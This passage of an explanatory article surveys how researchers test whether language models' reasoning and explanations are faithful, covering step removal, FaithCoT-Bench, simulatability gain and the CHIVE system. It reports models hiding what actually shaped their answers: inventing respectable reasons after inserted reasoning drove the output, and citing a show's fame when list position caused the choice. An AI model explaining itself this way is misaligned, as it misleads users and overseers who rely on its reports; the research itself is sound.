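A low acknowledgment rate therefore shows that explanations are incomplete, but not that they are unrelated to the answers. How much the incompleteness matters depends on what the explanation is used for. A user who wants to know whether flattery or authority swayed the model needs the explanation to mention the professor, even if the model did use the argument it gave.

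### Editing the written reasoning

If a chain of thought produces the answer, damaging it should affect the answer. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes two common tests. Early answering cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. The filler test replaces all the reasoning with dots. Lanham and colleagues, who introduced both tests in 2023, also planted mistakes in the reasoning to see whether they carried through to the answer. They found that the effect of such edits varied substantially from task to task.

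These tests apply only to reasoning that the model writes before its answer, since later text can't have influenced it.

Another version removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. With T steps, the score is:

score = (1 ÷ T) × sum over all steps i of |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except i)|

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 after reading its four claims about Texas. Removing the claim about 1836 doesn't change this probability. Removing the annexation lowers it to 0.55, removing the date of the war to 0.75, and removing the three-year figure to 0.91. The score is the average of the four changes (0, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.04), which is 0.16. A higher score means that the answer depends more on the written steps, which researchers have taken as a sign of faithfulness.

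Inserting text can show the same dependence. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Normally, over 99 percent of the lists included the expected item, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's thinking that gave a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible and others absurd, such as hatred of humans.

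When the inserted reasons were absurd, only 26 percent of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8 percent of the two Qwen models' lists still included the item, so the inserted reasoning clearly shaped the answers. But when the researchers asked why the item was missing, DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted reason only 5 percent of the time, Qwen3-235B 18 percent and Qwen3-8B 1 percent. The models usually invented a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

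With plausible reasons, the rates were 35, 71 and 14 percent. Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question for all samples, which would include lists that contained the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item 44 percent of the time when the reason was plausible, so its real disclosure rate may be higher. Including those lists can't explain Qwen3-8B's 1 percent. A chain of thought can therefore drive an answer even when the model's later explanation is false.

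Some researchers train models to depend on their reasoning. CASE trains a model to follow whatever chain of thought it receives, then blocks its direct access to the question while it writes the answer. Information about the question can still reach the answer through the model's internal representation of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 37 percent in faithfulness over the best earlier methods. They measured this mainly with the early-answering and filler tests and with related tests that swap the reasoning or the question, so the improvement means better explanations only if such tests measure faithfulness.

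### Comparing edit tests with human labels

FaithCoT-Bench makes it possible to check one of these tests against people's judgments. The benchmark contains 1,364 chains of thought from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions, and experts labelled almost all of them as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues audited it in July 2026. Their results, as AUROC for detecting unfaithful explanations, were:

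| Score | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The step-removal scores cover 633 explanations from the two open models, while the judge's scores cover all four models. On the same 633 explanations, the judge scored 0.77 overall.

Step removal did worse than guessing, because it tended to give higher scores to explanations that people called unfaithful than to those they called faithful. The proposed cause is that a model that can solve a problem can also fill a gap in its reasoning. If someone deletes the annexation date from the Texas explanation, a model that knows the history still answers "yes", so the score is low even if the model did compare the dates. A model that can't solve the problem unaided needs the explanation to reach the answer, so the score is high even if the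 model wrote the explanation to fit an answer it already had.

The average scores fit this account. Faithful explanations of right answers averaged 0.23, while the other three groups averaged between 0.37 and 0.41. Faithful explanations of wrong answers scored almost as high as unfaithful ones. The score therefore seems to measure whether the model needs the text, not whether the text describes how the model reached its answer.

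Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in their hint test, where the labels came from changes in the answer instead of from annotators. Step removal had an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.25 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the faithful examples in that test were all problems the model had solved without help, so the proposed cause of the reversal would give them low scores. The result is therefore stronger evidence for that cause than for the human labels.

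Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to 0.65, still below the 0.70 reached by flagging every wrong answer. Flagging wrong answers works better because 45 percent of their explanations were unfaithful, compared with 14 percent for right answers. This difference also improves the judge's result, since its scores partly track whether the answer is wrong. The judge is much weaker among wrong answers alone, which account for 69 percent of the unfaithful explanations. Entailment scores and premise graphs were close to chance overall.

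Other edit tests may work better than step removal. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation by Zaman and Srivastava that ranked the filler and early-answering tests among the most reliable measures. But Angdembay and colleagues cite work by the same two researchers in which prominent faithfulness measures often failed to beat random baselines, so a high ranking is only weak evidence that a test is reliable.

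Until 27 July 2026, the documentation for FaithCoT-Bench had the codes for right and wrong answers reversed. An analysis that relied on that version would have swapped the last two columns of the table, so anyone reusing the benchmark should also check which version of the documentation they followed.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests become less useful when models stop following the hints, since there are then few changed answers to explain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that doesn't depend on catching a failure. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will answer to similar questions:

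1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, usually another model, sees the question, the answer and a similar new question, and predicts the model's new answer.
3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If the model explains its Texas answer by saying that the annexation came before the war, an observer should expect it to answer "no" to the same question about California, which the United States acquired through the war. But that prediction also depends on what the model has learned about California. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by using questions that contain the relevant facts. For example, a question might give a short patient profile and ask the model to predict heart disease. The new question then describes another patient who differs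 in at most two features.

They measure the improvement with the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 0.30, so the explanation removed 30 percent of the observer's errors. A rise from 50 to 56 percent would be a gain of only 0.12. A negative gain means the explanation made the observer's predictions worse.

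Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, with five models as observers, the gain ranged from 11 percent for Qwen3-0.6B to 37 percent for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 reached 35 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 28 percent. The gain also varied widely with the kind of question, averaging 43 percent on predicting diabetes but 6 percent on moral dilemmas. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions clearly worse (−30 percent).

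In one dilemma, a car would hit four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate was 6 to 9 percent for the frontier models listed and about 13 to 15 percent for the smallest ones. These figures include cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway and the explanation just failed to help. They also include some cases where the model answered inconsistently and nobody could have predicted its answer.

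### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

A sensible explanation might help an observer no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows averages for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's |
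|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than another model's, which suggests that they contain some information about how the models decide. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. Most of the gain reflects the features of a patient or an employee that any capable model would name as relevant, so a gain of 0.30 doesn't mean that an explanation is 30 percent faithful. Comparing a model's own explanation with another model's isolates faithfulness better than the gain does.

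The gain also depends on the observer. Qwen3-32B improved from 65 to 77 percent and Gemini 3 Flash from 79 to 84 percent, normalized gains of about 34 and 23 percent. Part of the improvement came from observers predicting fewer changes that did not occur. When the model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 20 percent with it.

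People may benefit less than these figures suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61 to 63 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. One participant's written comment shows how an explanation can create unwarranted confidence. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant took this to mean that it would judge police officers' work dangerous, although the comparison didn't settle that question.

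The study was small and used GPT-4, an old model. Still, an explanation that makes users much more confident but hardly more accurate is plausible without being very useful, so a test with people should record confidence as well as accuracy.

### Explaining behaviour from real conversations

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a less favourable result. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to prompts taken mostly from real conversations. An investigating model then edits the prompt, usually 5 to 15 times, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

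For example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it misstated the range in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

Each experiment gives a claim known to be true or false, such as "renaming the parameters would change this behaviour". The claim is true if the edit shifted the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it shifted it by at most 15. Observers saw the conversation, with or without the model's explanation of what it had done, and judged the claims.

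Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not make any of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, more accurate. Training the models on the investigations' findings helped weaker observers but made stronger ones less accurate, because the trained models confidently proposed specific causes that were often wrong.

The choice of model can't easily explain why these results differ from Mayne and colleagues', since both studies include Qwen3-8B. Its explanations produced a gain of 29 percent in their study and none in this one. The strength of the observers can't easily explain the difference either, because the weaker observers also didn't benefit from the untrained models' explanations.

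The tasks are the likelier reason, as Karvonen and colleagues also suggest. A patient profile lists only a few features, so almost any explanation will name some that matter. A long conversation contains many possible causes of a model's behaviour, and CHIVE selects behaviour that is surprising. For example, a model that misreads a function because of its parameter names probably won't name them as the cause, and another model couldn't easily guess the cause either. If most of the gain on patient profiles comes from general good sense, the gain should be smaller on tasks where good sense doesn't reveal the cause.

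CHIVE also found false reasons in ordinary chains of thought. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and wrote that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. Fame may have played some part, but the explanation left out the main cause, which was the show's position. A reader could not have discovered this without changing the order.

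Tools that read activity inside the model didn't help observers either. Claude Opus 4.8 judged claims about Gemma 3 27B with an AUROC of 0.814 when it had only the conversation, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it had any of three such tools. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them.

### Why the measures disagree

Studies that apply two measures to the same cases often find that the measures conflict. In Angdembay and colleagues' data, the results of step removal contradict both the human labels and the hint test. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the chain of thought passes a test of its influence on the answer, while the explanation given afterwards fails. Measures also diverged when Sun trained models to do well on one of them. C2-Faith uses the term "faithfulness" for another property.

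Faithfulness tests conflict partly because they measure different things. Reasoning can be necessary for an answer but omit the hint that led to that answer. An explanation can help predict a model's usual decisions but give the wrong reason for one of them. A report that a model is "80 percent faithful" should therefore state which test was used, what kind of explanation was tested and how the explanations were classified.

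Human labels alone can't show which measure is right, because annotators don't see what caused the model's answer either and, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, can judge only plausibility. The annotators of FaithCoT-Bench may also have known which answers were wrong, which could have made them more likely to call the reasoning unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why "unfaithful" labels are concentrated on wrong answers.

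The labels still have some value because unfaithfulness can leave signs in the text. If the steps lead to "no" but the answer is "yes", a reader can see that the steps don't account for the answer. An annotator can label an explanation "unfaithful" on such evidence, but a label of "faithful" means only that the annotator found no such sign. In one of Angdembay and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 8B failed a mathematics problem, then received a hint and wrote a coherent derivation of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. An annotator who saw only the second attempt would have had no reason to label the explanation unfaithful. A judge that agrees with human labels can therefore replace a careful reader, but it may miss the same cases.

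Tests with a known cause avoid this limit, but only for the cause that the researchers changed. Their results also depend on how the researchers create the examples. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, using two kinds of artificial example. In one, the researchers had told the model to justify a given answer. In the other, a hint had changed the model's answer and the model hadn't mentioned it. Classifiers trained on the first kind recognised similar examples easily but did no better than chance on explanations that people had labelled. Those trained on the second kind transferred in some combinations of model and task, with an average AUROC of 0.62 for Llama on wrong answers. Anyone building a test set for a new detector should therefore prefer answers changed by a hint to justifications written on request.
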